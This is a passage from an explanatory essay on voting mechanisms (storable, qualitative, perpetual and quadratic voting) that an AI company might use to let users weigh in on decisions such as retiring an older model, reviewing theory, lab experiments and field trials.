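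Tideman and Tullock acknowledged that coalitions could distort the results, but suspected that their process was less vulnerable than most voting methods. That seems too optimistic for yes-or-no decisions, because two people who collude under majority rule still have only two votes.

A cap on reports would limit the effect of exaggeration. If nobody could report more than $100, it would take about 100 people to outweigh the 1,000 opponents. But a user who really stood to lose $5,000 could also report only $100, so the company would miss the strong preferences it was trying to detect.

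The company could also ask only a random sample of users. If it picked 1,000 out of 100,000, the chance that two particular conspirators would both be included would be about 1 in 10,000. But if ten honest users would suffer very large losses, there is about a 90% chance that the sample would include none of them.

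## Fixed budgets of votes across several decisions

Payments discourage exaggeration because money spent on one decision can't be spent on another. A fixed budget of votes can do the same without money, as long as it covers more than one decision. Suppose Dana and Viktor disagree about whether to keep an older model and about whether the chatbot should remember past conversations. Getting her way is worth 2 units to Dana on the model and 1 on memory, while getting his way is worth 1 unit to Viktor on the model and 2 on memory. If the company tosses a coin for each decision, each of them can expect 1.5 units. If each has a single vote to use on either decision, Dana uses hers on the model, Viktor uses his on memory, and both get 2 units. Dana gains nothing by claiming that both decisions are vital, because she still has only one vote. Nobody has to know whether her units are larger than Viktor's,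 because each of them only compares how much the two decisions matter to them.

### Quotas for strong opinions

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that with enough decisions, trades of this kind can recover almost everything a company would gain from knowing people's true preferences. In their procedure, people report how strongly they feel about every decision, but they can give each answer only a fixed number of times. Suppose people are equally likely to be strongly for, mildly for, mildly against or strongly against any proposal. With 100 proposals, everyone has to give each answer exactly 25 times. The company then treats the answers as true and picks the option with the higher total. If Dana swapped a "strongly for" with a "mildly for", she would be more likely to win the decision she cares less about and to lose the one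 she cares more about, so she does best by being as honest as the quotas allow.

The quotas force people to lie about some proposals. If Dana is strongly in favor of 29 proposals and her quota is 25, she has to understate her feelings about four of them. With 100 proposals, the number she strongly favors typically differs from her quota by about 4. With 10,000 proposals and a quota of 2,500, it differs by about 43, which is a tenth as large a share of the proposals. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced lies shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate honesty, but the main theorem still holds.

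To set the quotas, a developer has to know in advance how often each user will hold each opinion, though not on which decisions. If Dana feels strongly about 80 proposals out of 100 and the quotas allow 50 strong answers, she has to misreport her opinion on at least 30, and adding more proposals doesn't reduce the share she misreports. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman call these informational requirements "severe" in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2005).

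The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are independent, so that knowing one person's opinion of a proposal doesn't help predict anyone else's. To protect against collusion, the company looks for groups whose answers fit together in a way that independent preferences would not produce, and replaces their answers with random ones. Thousands of people who sincerely wanted to keep GPT-4o would appear to be colluding.

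AI development involves many decisions that could be linked. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, identify collective choices at every stage, from collecting and labeling data to setting training objectives and adjusting the finished system. But these choices are very different and affect different people, whereas the theorem is about many copies of the same problem.

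### Cumulative, storable and qualitative voting

Simpler budgets don't require the developer to know anything about users' preferences. Everyone gets the same number of votes and can distribute them freely.

Cumulative voting applies this idea to candidates in a single election, so it doesn't let people trade influence on one question for influence on another. When there are several seats to fill, a minority has a better chance of electing somebody if it puts all its votes on one candidate. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, note that Illinois used cumulative voting for the lower house of its legislature until 1980, and that it is common in elections for corporate boards.

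Storable votes give each person a fixed budget of votes to use across several decisions. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed them in *Storable Votes* (2002) for groups that make a series of yes-or-no decisions, with the European Central Bank's regular meetings on interest rates in mind. In the version that Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested, each person has one regular vote per decision and a stock of bonus votes to add whenever they like. People know how much the current decision matters to them but not how much later ones will, so they have to judge whether to use bonus votes now or save them.

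Hortala-Vallve (2012) independently developed qualitative voting, in which people vote on all the decisions at once and know in advance how much they care about each. *Qualitative voting* shows that for two people and two decisions, no rule without payments does better on average if every combination of preferences is equally likely. With three people, one strong preference outweighs two weak ones combined if it is more than twice as strong as each. But qualitative voting is the best available rule only when strong preferences are at least three times as strong as weak ones. Between two and three times, a rule that always sided with the lone strong voter would give people a reason to lie about their preferences.

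Neither storable nor qualitative voting is strategyproof, because the best way to spend votes depends on what others do. Hortala-Vallve's thesis, *Strategic agents in voting games*, shows that no strategyproof rule can both respond to strength of preference and always adopt what everyone wants. This extends an impossibility result for single decisions to any number of decisions.

### One hundred users and three decisions

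Suppose 100 users have three votes each and face three decisions: whether to keep an older model, whether to shorten the chatbot's answers and whether to turn on its memory by default. Seventy users are on one side of all three and thirty are on the other. Under majority rule, the seventy win all three decisions and have no reason to trade, so the thirty can't bargain for a concession.

If the thirty put all their votes on the model and the seventy spread theirs evenly, the minority wins that decision 90 to 70 and loses the other two 70 to 0. This result also maximizes the utilitarian sum if each vote represents the same stake, because the minority then has 90 units at stake in the model and the majority has 70.

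More generally, suppose there are T decisions and T votes each, and that a minority with a share s of the users puts everything on one decision while the others spread their votes evenly. The minority wins if s × T is larger than 1 − s, or:

T > (1 − s) / s

The right-hand side equals the break-even ratio of a minority's average loss to a majority's average gain, because someone who casts T votes where others cast one counts as caring T times as much. A minority of 30% needs three decisions, one of 1.5% needs 66, and one of 0.1%, the share OpenAI reported for GPT-4o, needs 1,000.

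So far the majority hasn't reacted. It has 210 votes, so if it expects the minority to put 90 on the model, it can put 91 there and still win every other decision. But then the minority has a reason to move its votes to another decision. In the table, each side in turn changes its plan to beat the other's latest one.

| Minority's votes on model, answers, memory | Majority's votes on model, answers, memory | What the minority wins |
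|---|---|---|
| 90, 0, 0 | 70, 70, 70 | Model |
| 90, 0, 0 | 91, 60, 59 | Nothing |
| 0, 90, 0 | 91, 60, 59 | Answers |
| 0, 90, 0 | 28, 91, 91 | Nothing |
| 30, 30, 30 | 28, 91, 91 | Model |
| 30, 30, 30 | 70, 70, 70 | Nothing |

After the last row, the minority would go back to putting 90 votes on the model, and the cycle would start again. No pair of fixed plans is stable. However the majority divides its 210 votes, at least one decision gets no more than 70, so the minority could win that decision by putting all 90 of its votes there. But the majority could then beat any division of those 90 votes by one vote on every decision, using only 93 of its own.

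Game theorists call this kind of contest a Colonel Blotto game, after a commander who must divide an army among several battlefields without knowing where the enemy will be. Both sides do best by being unpredictable. *Democracy for Polarized Committees* (Casella, Laslier and Macé, 2017) studies storable votes as a Blotto game. If members of each side can talk to one another, the two sides act like commanders with unequal armies; otherwise, each voter also has to guess what their own allies will do. In the paper's laboratory experiments, minorities won about as often as theory predicts, even though participants didn't follow the predicted strategies. Participants did understand that a minority has to concentrate its votes where the majority doesn't expect it.

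But a minority that chooses its target at random no longer shows which decision it cares about most. And if the thirty care only about the model and everyone knows it, the majority can predict their votes and win all three decisions if just 21 of its members each move one vote to the model. GPT-4o's supporters campaigned in public, so their votes would have been easy to predict. However, people who barely care about a decision may not bother to organize against those who care a lot. Storable votes work best when people's opponents know which side they are on but not how much each decision matters to them.

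### Laboratory evidence

Casella, Gelman and Palfrey created that kind of uncertainty in their main experiment, with 182 students at Caltech and UCLA. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row. For each proposal, a computer gave every student a random value between −100 and 100, which determined how much money they earned if the vote went their way. Students had one regular vote per proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals.

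The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0 meant a coin toss settled every disagreement and 100 meant the side with the higher total value always won. Compared with ordinary voting, storable votes raised the score by an average of 38 points in groups of two and 4 points in groups of six, and lowered it by 3 points in groups of three. Two people who disagree always tie under ordinary voting, so they have the most to gain. In a group of three, majority voting already does well, and someone who has saved votes can overrule the other two on the last proposal even if it hardly matters to them.

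The best strategy is hard to work out, and most students didn't find it. But nearly all of them spent more votes on proposals that mattered more to them, which was enough to bring the results close to the theoretical predictions.

These groups had no permanent minority, but Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008) studied groups that did in the published version of *Minorities and Storable Votes*. Their subjects were 167 students at Caltech, UCLA and Princeton, mostly in committees where three people always opposed the other two, so the minority would have won nothing under majority rule. Each committee voted on two proposals, and each member had one regular vote on each proposal plus two bonus votes. In some sessions a computer drew a separate intensity of preference for every member, and in others all members on the same side had the same intensity.

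| Committee | Intensities within each side | Predicted minority wins | Actual minority wins | Minority member's earnings from votes as a share of a majority member's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | Separate | 19% | About 15% | 16–20% |
| 5 against 4 | Separate | 25% | About 23% | 30% |
| 3 against 2 | Shared | 25% | 22–26% | 32–44% |

On a similar 0–100 scale, storable votes scored 2 points higher than majority rule when everyone on the same side felt equally strongly, and 10 points lower when they didn't. Minorities therefore gained a good deal with little loss to the total, but the total rose only slightly, and only when intensities were shared.

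That difference becomes more important in large populations. If millions of people have separate, random intensities, the average intensity is almost the same on both sides, so the larger side nearly always has more at stake in total. Casella and colleagues conclude that in very large groups, efficiency justifies protecting a minority only if its members feel strongly about the same decisions. People who depend on the same AI model may well be such a minority.

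The experiments can't show whether real users have equal amounts at stake overall, because the researchers drew everyone's intensities from the same range. Evidence from outside the laboratory is encouraging but partly hypothetical. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) asked student election voters at Columbia University where they would use one bonus vote, then simulated the results. A minority with particularly intense preferences had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest, and when it won, the total benefit rose in 85–95% of cases.

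### Who writes the questions

Anyone who can add or split questions can change the results without altering any votes. Suppose the company splits the model decision into whether to keep the older model and whether to keep its original personality, and the thirty users have no interest in one without the other. Each person now has four votes to spread over four decisions, so the thirty have 120 votes. They lose both halves by 70 to 60 if they put 60 votes on each, and if they put all 120 on one half, they win it but lose the other.

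Adding questions can also help a minority. If the company adds seven questions on which everyone agrees and gives each user ten votes, ten people who put all their votes on the model can outvote ninety who spread theirs evenly, 100 to 90. The ninety could avoid this by spending no votes on the undisputed questions, but they would have to notice which questions those were.

Hortala-Vallve acknowledges that people have a clear incentive to manipulate the agenda. He recommends the rule when circumstances determine the list of questions, as when a divorcing couple divides its property, or when enough voters agree on the list beforehand. Neither condition holds when a company decides for itself what to ask its users. The company could reduce suspicion by letting users propose questions and having someone independent set the final list before anyone votes.

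### Users who care about one question

As with a budget for a single decision, users who put all three votes on the model submit the same ballot whether they would lose $5 or $5,000. Someone with a lot at stake in several decisions can also look less concerned than someone with almost nothing at stake in one. If Dana would lose $500 on the model and $500 on memory, she has to divide her three votes between them, while Viktor can put all three on the model to avoid losing $5.

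Hortala-Vallve showed that if a rule for deciding two questions treats all people equally and both questions equally, and gives no one an incentive to lie, it must treat someone who cares enormously about both the same as someone who cares slightly about both.

Votes reveal even less about intensity in large electorates. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2020), which compares storable votes with quadratic voting in California, explains that when many people vote independently, each person does best by putting all their bonus votes on one question. A company with millions of users might as well give each one a regular vote per question and a single bonus vote. The bonus votes would show which question each person considers most important, but not by how much.

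### Giving past losers more weight

Perpetual voting, which the computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, also links a series of decisions, but users don't have to budget anything. The rule gives people more weight after they lose and less after they win. In one version, a person who has won n decisions has a weight of 1/(n + 1).

If the same seventy users always oppose the same thirty, the seventy win the first decision by 70 to 30. Each of the seventy then has a weight of one half, so they win the next by 35 to 30. After two wins their combined weight is about 23, so the thirty win the third decision. Over ten decisions the thirty win three, in proportion to their numbers.

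Lackner's rule protects minorities from losing every time, but it doesn't measure how strongly they feel. The thirty win the third decision even if they don't care about it, and they might have given up all their later wins to keep the model in the first. A user who wants a popular proposal and is sure it will pass can also manipulate the rule by voting against it, which gives them a loser's extra weight in the next decision.

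## Quadratic voting

Under storable votes, every extra vote on a question costs the same as the first, which encourages people to put all their votes on one question. Quadratic voting instead charges more for each extra vote on the same question. Casting v votes costs v squared, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. People can pay in money or, if there are several decisions, in voice credits.

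Theodore Groves and John Ledyard suggested quadratic charges for public goods in 1977, and Glen Weyl proposed them for yes-or-no votes in 2012. Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, reached the same rule from the expected externality mechanism. That mechanism's charges are complicated, but in a large group where neither side starts out ahead, they are very close to the square of a person's bid.

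### Why the price is squared

Suppose getting her way on a question is worth u dollars to Dana, and she thinks each vote she casts has a chance q of deciding the result. Casting v votes then gives her an expected gain of q × u × v, and she pays v². She wants to maximize:

q × u × v − v²

One more vote is always worth q × u to her, while the cost of adding to her votes rises in step with the number she already has, at a rate of 2v. She stops when the two are equal:

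v = q × u / 2

If everyone has the same q, people cast votes in proportion to what they have at stake, so the side with more at stake in total wins.

No other power has this property. If v votes cost v^a, where a is greater than 1, the same calculation gives:

v = (q × u / a)^(1/(a − 1))

Votes are now proportional to u raised to the power 1/(a − 1), which equals u only when a is 2. Lalley and Weyl (2015) proved a more general version in *Quadratic Voting*. If people take their chance of affecting the outcome as given, then among prices that rise smoothly and treat votes for and against alike, only those proportional to the square of the number of votes always make the side with more at stake win. As a approaches 1, the person with the strongest preference decides the outcome. As a grows, the rule approaches one person, one vote.

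If 90 of 100 users would each gain 1 unit from retiring a model and the other 10 would each lose 12, the losses total 120 and the gains 90, so the utilitarian sum favors keeping the model. If the 10 would each lose only 5, their losses total 50 and the sum favors retiring it. The table compares four rules, with votes set at 1 for each user with a mild preference.

| Price of v votes | 10 users with stake 12 against 90 with stake 1 | 10 users with stake 5 against 90 with stake 1 |
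|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 1,440 to 90, keep | 250 to 90, keep |
| v² | 120 to 90, keep | 50 to 90, retire |
| v³ | 35 to 90, retire | 22 to 90, retire |
| One vote each | 10 to 90, retire | 10 to 90, retire |

The lower price gives the minority too much weight, so the model is kept in both cases, while the cubic price gives it too little, so the model is retired in both. Under the squared price, the 10 users win exactly when each has more than 9 times as much at stake as each of the others, which is the break-even ratio for a 10% minority.

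Suppose one unit is worth $100 and everyone thinks a vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result. Each of the 90 buys half a vote for 25 cents, and each of the 10 buys six votes for $36. The model stays by 60 votes to 45, and the company collects $382.50. Lalley and Weyl suggest returning the money by giving each person the average of what everybody else paid. The 90 then get $3.86 each and the 10 get $3.50 each. Nobody's refund depends on their own votes, so it gives them no reason to buy more or fewer. Each member of the losing majority gains $3.61 after the refund but misses out on something worth $100, so the compensation is very small.

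Unlike in the pivot mechanism, people pay for every vote, whether or not it changes the outcome. But quadratic voting lacks the pivot mechanism's guarantee that honesty is the best strategy whatever others do, because the right number of votes depends on q, which depends on how everyone else votes.

### Large elections and rare extremists

The derivation assumed that q is the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, asked what happens when people work out q for themselves. In their model, every member of a group votes on a choice between two options. Each person's stake is private and drawn independently from the same distribution, which has upper and lower limits and is known to everyone. People pay in money, and an extra dollar is worth the same to each of them. Near a tie, the outcome shifts gradually from one option to the other.

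Under these assumptions, quadratic voting loses a share of the possible benefit that shrinks toward zero as the group grows. But q is not the same for everyone. If the average stake is zero, so that neither side has an advantage beforehand, people buy votes almost in proportion to their stakes. If one side has the advantage and the outcome switches fairly sharply near a tie, a few people on the other side behave very differently.

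Suppose most users want a model retired, and the most that anyone could lose by its retirement is $10,000. Someone with that much to lose would spend up to $10,000 to reverse the decision, enough to buy 100 votes. If the majority led by only 20 votes, anyone who stood to lose more than $400 would gain by buying enough votes to overturn the result. A large group would contain many such people, so the lead couldn't last. If the majority led by 500 votes, nobody would try to overturn the result. A close result would then be very unlikely, so members of the majority would stop buying votes and the lead would shrink. The lead therefore settles near 100 votes, just high enough to deter all but the most extreme opponents.

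Occasionally the group includes an extremist who buys about 100 votes and overturns the decision alone. The probability of this is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of voters. In this equilibrium, the majority votes only because such an extremist might be present. These mistakes are rare enough that quadratic voting still comes close to the highest possible total welfare.

The lead stays near 100 votes however many users there are. With 1,000 users, each buys about a tenth of a vote for 1 cent. With a million, each buys a ten-thousandth of a vote for a hundred-millionth of a dollar. A serious objection to the theory, discussed below, is that real people might never do this.

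Some of the assumptions fit users of an AI model badly. Their stakes aren't independent, since a single announcement can change how thousands of people feel at once. Nobody knows the distribution of stakes either. If they did, the company could work out which side had more to lose and would hardly need a vote. The voting model also assumes that each person acts alone, without allies or extra accounts.

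### Money and voice credits

When people buy votes with money, their votes measure willingness to pay, which depends partly on wealth. Squaring the price does not cancel the influence of wealth, although some people think it does because spending 100 times as much buys only 10 times as many votes. Under the formula, people buy votes in proportion to how much the outcome is worth to them in dollars. If Ruth has ten times Dana's income and would pay ten times as much for the same benefit, she will find it worthwhile to buy ten times as many votes, even at 100 times the total cost.

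The appendix to Casella and Sanchez works out how people should spend voice credits if every vote on every question has the same chance of mattering. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be a person's stakes in the different questions, and B the budget. The best number of votes on question k is:

v_k = √B × u_k / √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

Suppose Dana has 100 credits and four questions, on which her stakes are $400, $200, $200 and $100. The square root of the sum of her squared stakes is $500, so she casts 8, 4, 4 and 2 votes, which use 64, 16, 16 and 4 credits. Her votes show how much each question matters to her compared with the others, not only which one matters most.

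As with storable votes, however, the overall size of her stakes does not affect her ballot. Someone with stakes of $4, $2, $2 and $1 would cast the same one.

Credits also limit how many votes a person can cast on one question. Someone with 100 credits can cast at most 10 votes, even if losing would be catastrophic for them. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are devoted to a model and spend all their credits on keeping it. Their 10,000 votes would lose if 10,001 of the other 999,000 users, about 1%, each cast one vote against keeping it.

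Finding that 1% wouldn't be hard. A user who spends one credit on a vote to retire the model still has 99 left, enough for 9.95 votes on a favorite question instead of 10. That trade makes sense for anyone who cares about retiring the model about a tenth as much as about their favorite question. If each devoted user would lose $1,000 and each opponent would gain $1, the group with $1 million at stake loses to the group with about $10,000. If votes were bought with money instead of credits, each devoted user could have bought a thousand times as many as each opponent.

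A bigger budget doesn't help, because everybody gets it. With 10,000 credits the 1,000 users could cast 100 votes each, but opponents who again spent 1% of their budgets would cast 10 each, and the result would be the same.

The squared price in fact makes credits weaker protection for a small minority than storable votes are. Suppose there are K questions, and a minority with share s of the users puts everything on one while the others spread their credits evenly. Each minority member casts √B votes on it, and each of the others casts √(B/K). The minority wins if:

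K > ((1 − s) / s)²

For storable votes, the right-hand side was the same ratio without the square. A minority of 10% therefore needs more than 81 questions under quadratic voting, compared with more than 9 under storable votes, and a minority of 0.1% needs nearly a million, compared with 1,000. A company that adopts voice credits gets a much more informative ballot from each user but makes a small group with one overriding concern less likely to win.

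### Experiments with money

Goeree and Zhang tested the money version in a laboratory with groups of 3 or 11 people, who could each have a low or a high stake in either of two options. In the first twenty rounds, participants used both ordinary voting and quadratic bidding, in which each person received a refund equal to the average of what the others had paid. Each group then chose one of the two methods for the last twenty rounds. Of the 20 groups with 11 people, 18 chose bidding.

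| Group size | Benefit lost under majority voting | Benefit lost under quadratic bidding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 7% |
| 11 | 28% | 13% |

The losses under majority voting also occur in large groups. Goeree and Zhang show that if stakes follow a bell curve centered on zero, majority rule captures only about 80% of the achievable benefit in a very large electorate. Adding voters doesn't help, because the larger side still fairly often has less at stake in total.

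Participants with low stakes bought more votes than theory recommends, while those with high stakes bought about the right number. This pattern is consistent with people overestimating their chance of casting the deciding vote, and the mistake did little damage. But a single vote has a real chance of tipping the result in a group of 11 and almost none among a million users. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a committee but much weaker evidence for a user base of that size.

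### The four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tried a version without money on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four propositions being prepared for the state ballot, on bilingual education, immigration enforcement, teachers' tenure and public votes on infrastructure bonds. Participants first said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the four propositions according to importance. The researchers then randomly assigned them to storable votes or quadratic voting. For each proposition that passed, the researchers promised $250 to an organization that supported it.

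The much simplified quadratic ballot let each person cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2, with at most one vote per proposition. Someone who voted on only one proposition therefore had twice the weight there as someone who voted on all four, but no influence on the other three.

Quadratic voting and majority rule gave the same result on all four propositions, although the quadratic vote on immigration was very close, at 124.6 to 124.4. To estimate what would happen with other voters from the same population, the researchers drew 10,000 new electorates at random from their 313 quadratic voters. On a scale where deciding everything by coin toss scores 0% and the greatest achievable benefit scores 100%, majority rule scored about 94% and quadratic voting about 98%. Using people's actual ballots, quadratic voting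 recovered 64% of the benefit that majority rule had missed. None of the differences in average benefit was statistically significant.

A minority won at least one proposition in about 30% of the simulated elections. When people voted as they had in the survey, 36% of the elections with a minority victory produced a lower total than majority rule would have. Much of this shortfall came from people overusing the heavy vote. Based on their own points, 24% should have chosen the single vote with a weight of 2, but 40% did. Casella and Sanchez found that adding an ordinary vote on every proposition improved the results because it limited how far people could concentrate their votes.

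The researchers measured benefit in points, and everyone had 100, so a person whose family faced deportation counted for as much in total as somebody with no strong interest in any of the four propositions. This limitation matters more for AI products than for ballot propositions. It is also the main weakness of voice credits, so the measure couldn't have detected that weakness in them.

### Quadratic surveys

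A company can also use quadratic voting to survey opinion without making the result binding. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, compared this kind of survey with the Likert scale, the usual set of options from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". In February 2016 they asked 4,850 registered US voters from a commercial survey panel about ten policies, from gun background checks to equal pay. One group used a seven-point Likert scale, another had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies, and a third did both.

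The quadratic survey took more work than the Likert survey, but about 65% of people completed it, compared with 68% for the Likert. They spent 132 seconds on the questions instead of 102, and changed their answers about five times instead of once. Answers also bunched less at the extremes, but the vote budget alone would have produced some of that. A person who feels strongly about all ten policies can cast only three votes on each, out of a possible ten, and will look moderate on every one.

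*I can show what I really like* reports two randomized experiments that tested the accuracy of survey answers by comparing them with choices people had a real incentive to make honestly. One experiment was on public opinion and the other was a user study of a computer interface. A quadratic survey with enough credits matched those choices better than a Likert scale did, with a medium to large effect. The user study is close to what an AI company would want from a survey about features.

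In preliminary results from a third experiment, Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) found no significant advantage over the Likert scale when people had a fixed budget of credits but every vote used the same number, or when the credits required rose with the square of the votes but there was no budget. The advantage apparently depends on combining the two, so a company that only asked users to divide 100 points among features shouldn't assume it would get the same improvement.

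### Use by legislators and residents

In spring 2021 the Democratic caucus of the Colorado House of Representatives had $50 million to spend and more than 80 bills that needed funding. According to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, the caucus used quadratic voting to set its priorities, as it had done before, and the Democrats in the state Senate ran a poll of their own. The ballots were anonymous and the results weren't binding.

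Quadratic voting suits this setting unusually well. Legislators have broadly similar stakes in the whole list, they know the bills, and there are enough of them that spending credits on one means a real sacrifice on others. Party leaders also have good reason to want the information, since most of the 80 bills might win a majority in a show of hands, which would overspend the $50 million.

State agencies in Colorado also used quadratic voting, but the governor's office did not adopt some of the results, which disappointed some participants. An AI company that polled its users but kept the final decision for itself would risk disappointing some of them too.

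RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes a pilot in Harlem in which residents voted on local spending proposals. The organization concluded that online quadratic voting can be secure and practical for local government, and that access to the ballot and understanding of it mattered most. RadicalxChange promotes quadratic voting and supplied the software in Colorado, so it isn't a neutral evaluator. Both cases show that ordinary groups can complete a quadratic ballot, but we would need a comparison with another voting rule to show that they chose better bills or projects as a result.

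### Misjudging the chance of being decisive

Votes are proportional to stakes only if people agree on q. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) uses heuristic approximations to examine what happens when the basic model fails, because exact proofs are extremely long even for the simplest case.

Users' errors in estimating how likely their votes are to be decisive can distort the result when those errors depend on which side users are on or how much they care. If all users think their votes are ten times as likely to be decisive as they really are, they all buy ten times as many, and the same side wins. If some overestimate and others underestimate, and the errors are unrelated to side or strength of preference, the errors roughly cancel in a large group.

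Kaplow and Kominers (2016) argue in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* that people won't buy votes in proportion to their stakes. Suppose a person would gain $10,000 from winning, and each vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. Under the formula, that person should buy 0.005 votes for $0.000025, and somebody with $100,000 at stake should buy 0.05 votes for a quarter of a cent. In practice, both would probably round up to a dollar and cast one vote, which would erase the tenfold difference between them. In the running example, the 90 people with a stake of 1 and the 10 people with a stake of 12 would each cast one vote, so the 10 would lose by 90 to 10 under a rule designed to protect them.

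Relatively few such people can outvote the rest. Suppose 250,000 voters spend $1 each without thinking about it. The other 750,000 are perfectly rational and notice that, with 250,000 votes already cast, each of them has only a tiny chance of changing the result. On Kaplow and Kominers's rough figures, a voter with $10,000 at stake would buy 0.04 votes, so if all 750,000 had that stake, they would buy 30,000 votes in total. Three-quarters of the electorate would then cast about a ninth of the votes.

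People might still spend more when they care more, without calculating anything. But if someone who cares ten times as much spends ten times as much money, they get only about 3.2 times as many votes. The result would lie somewhere between counting everyone equally and weighting people in proportion to how much they care.

Voice credits largely answer this objection. Voters don't have to decide whether a vote is worth a fraction of a cent, because the credits can't be used for anything else, and only the comparison between questions matters. That comparison can still mislead the company if voters think their votes are more likely to be decisive on some questions than on others. Suppose Dana cares twice as much about keeping an older model as about the chatbot's memory, but thinks a vote on memory is four times as likely to be decisive because the model has little chance of being kept. With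 100 credits and only those two questions, she does best to cast about 4.5 votes on the model and 8.9 on memory. The company would wrongly conclude that memory matters twice as much to her as the model. Publishing running totals would encourage this kind of voting, so a company that wants to learn what people care about should keep the totals secret until voting ends.

### Who turns out

Lalley and Weyl assume in their theorem that everyone votes. Kaplow and Kominers work out what happens if people vote only when their expected gain exceeds the trouble of voting, which varies from person to person and is unrelated to their preferences.

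With one vote each, a voter's expected gain is q × u, where q is the chance that one vote changes the outcome and u is the voter's stake. A person with twice the stake is therefore twice as likely to vote, so turnout alone makes an ordinary election reflect strength of preference. In quadratic voting, the expected gain after paying for the votes is q² × u² / 4, so turnout rises with the square of the stake. Those who turn out also buy votes in proportion to their stake. The two effects multiply, so a group's votes rise with the cube of its members' stakes. Based on total stakes, the 10 users with a stake of 5 should lose to the 90 with a stake of 1, by 50 to 90, but cubing the stakes means they would win by 1,250 to 90.

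Kaplow and Kominers don't expect this in practice. The chance of deciding a large election is so small that anyone who cared only about affecting the result would stay at home, yet millions vote, mostly out of duty, habit or a wish to say they voted. It then matters whether one side has more of those motives than the other. Low turnout does no harm if the people who vote are typical of those who don't.

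The people who vote on whether to retire an AI model surely wouldn't be typical of everyone eligible. Someone who talks to the model every day is more likely to open the notification than someone who has never selected it. Suppose 10 users each have a stake of 5 in keeping the model, and 90 others each have a stake of 1 in retiring it. If half of the first group and 5% of the second vote in proportion to their stakes, the model stays by 25 votes to 4.5, although the whole group had more to gain from retiring it. A head count would also give the wrong result, but only by 5 to 4.5, because it doesn't weight the votes of those who take part by their stakes, as quadratic voting does.

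Paying a random sample of users to complete the ballot would reduce the bias but leave most people without a vote. A company could also run an open ballot alongside the sample and compare the results. Kaplow and Kominers add that the rule may put people off because it's harder to understand and, in the money version, charges them for something they regard as a civic duty. Voice credits remove the charge, but people still have to work out how to spend them.

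### Fairness when people pay

In 2017, the philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher examined the ethics of quadratic voting with money and found that whether it beats majority rule on utilitarian grounds depends on how wealth is related to preferences. Quadratic voting does better when rich and poor people are spread evenly across both sides, because the extra votes of the rich roughly cancel out. Majority rule may do better if the rich mostly want one thing and the poor another.

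Suppose 60 users with modest incomes want to keep a free model, and 40 users with ten times the income want the company to spend the money on a premium one. Each person would benefit equally from getting their preferred model, but the poorer users would pay $1 each for it and the richer users $10. Under quadratic voting, the richer users would cast 400 votes for every 60 cast by the poorer users, and the premium model would win. A head count would keep the free model, which produces the larger total benefit.

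Their second argument, which doesn't depend on adding up benefits, is that people who are expected to accept losing a vote need to be able to see the procedure as having treated them as equals. Laurence and Sher doubt that any system of buying votes can meet this standard where wealth is very unequal, even if its decisions are good on average. A supporter of quadratic voting can point to the refunds, which move money from those who buy many votes to those who buy few. But in the earlier example, the refund left losing users $3.61 better off for missing something worth $100, which is unlikely to reassure people who think their say in the decision was for sale.

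The argument about legitimacy is weaker for a company than for a state. Nobody has a civic right to decide which models OpenAI offers, and subscribers already get choices that free users don't. But a company would hold such a vote partly so that the losers accept the outcome, and selling votes would defeat that purpose. The obvious solution is to give everyone equal voice credits, although these can't measure, as money could, whether a question matters a hundred times as much to Dana as to Viktor.

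### Questions that are partly factual

The case for quadratic voting assumes that people know what is good for them and disagree only because they want different things. But some disagreements about AI products are about facts, such as whether a model makes delusions worse in vulnerable users. A psychiatrist who has treated such patients probably knows more about that than most people who enjoy the model.

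In *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas (2025) studied votes in which everyone wants the correct decision but some people are better informed than others. They found that quadratic pricing can do worse than a constant price per vote, because a well-informed person then has to pay a lot to outvote a badly informed one.

Their simplest case has two voters. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 to each, Ruth judges correctly 90% of the time and Viktor 65%, and a tie counts as the wrong decision. Viktor has cast one vote. If Ruth abstains, the decision is right 65% of the time, which is worth 6.5 to her. She needs two votes to overrule him, which would raise the value to 9. At a constant price of 1 per vote, she pays 2 and ends up with 7, so she votes. If the price is the square of the number of votes, she pays 4 and ends up with 5, so she abstains and leaves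 the decision to Viktor, who is right less often.

Quadratic voting also has a good equilibrium here, in which Ruth casts one vote and Viktor none, and the rule doesn't determine which of the two equilibria they will reach. Benhaim and colleagues argue in an appendix that their finding holds under other ways of settling ties, but this example doesn't hold if ties are settled by a coin toss, because Ruth could then force a tie with a single vote. That would make the decision right 77.5% of the time and leave her with 6.75, slightly more than she gets by abstaining.

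A broader problem, which doesn't depend on ties, is that votes proportional to stakes give no extra weight to knowledge. The people who care most about a model aren't necessarily those who best understand how it affects them. A company can partly address this by having clinicians and researchers assess the evidence of harm and publish their findings, then asking users how much they would mind losing the model. Users would still have to decide whether to believe the assessment, and those most attached to the model have the most reason to disbelieve it.

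## Organised campaigns, collusion and fake accounts

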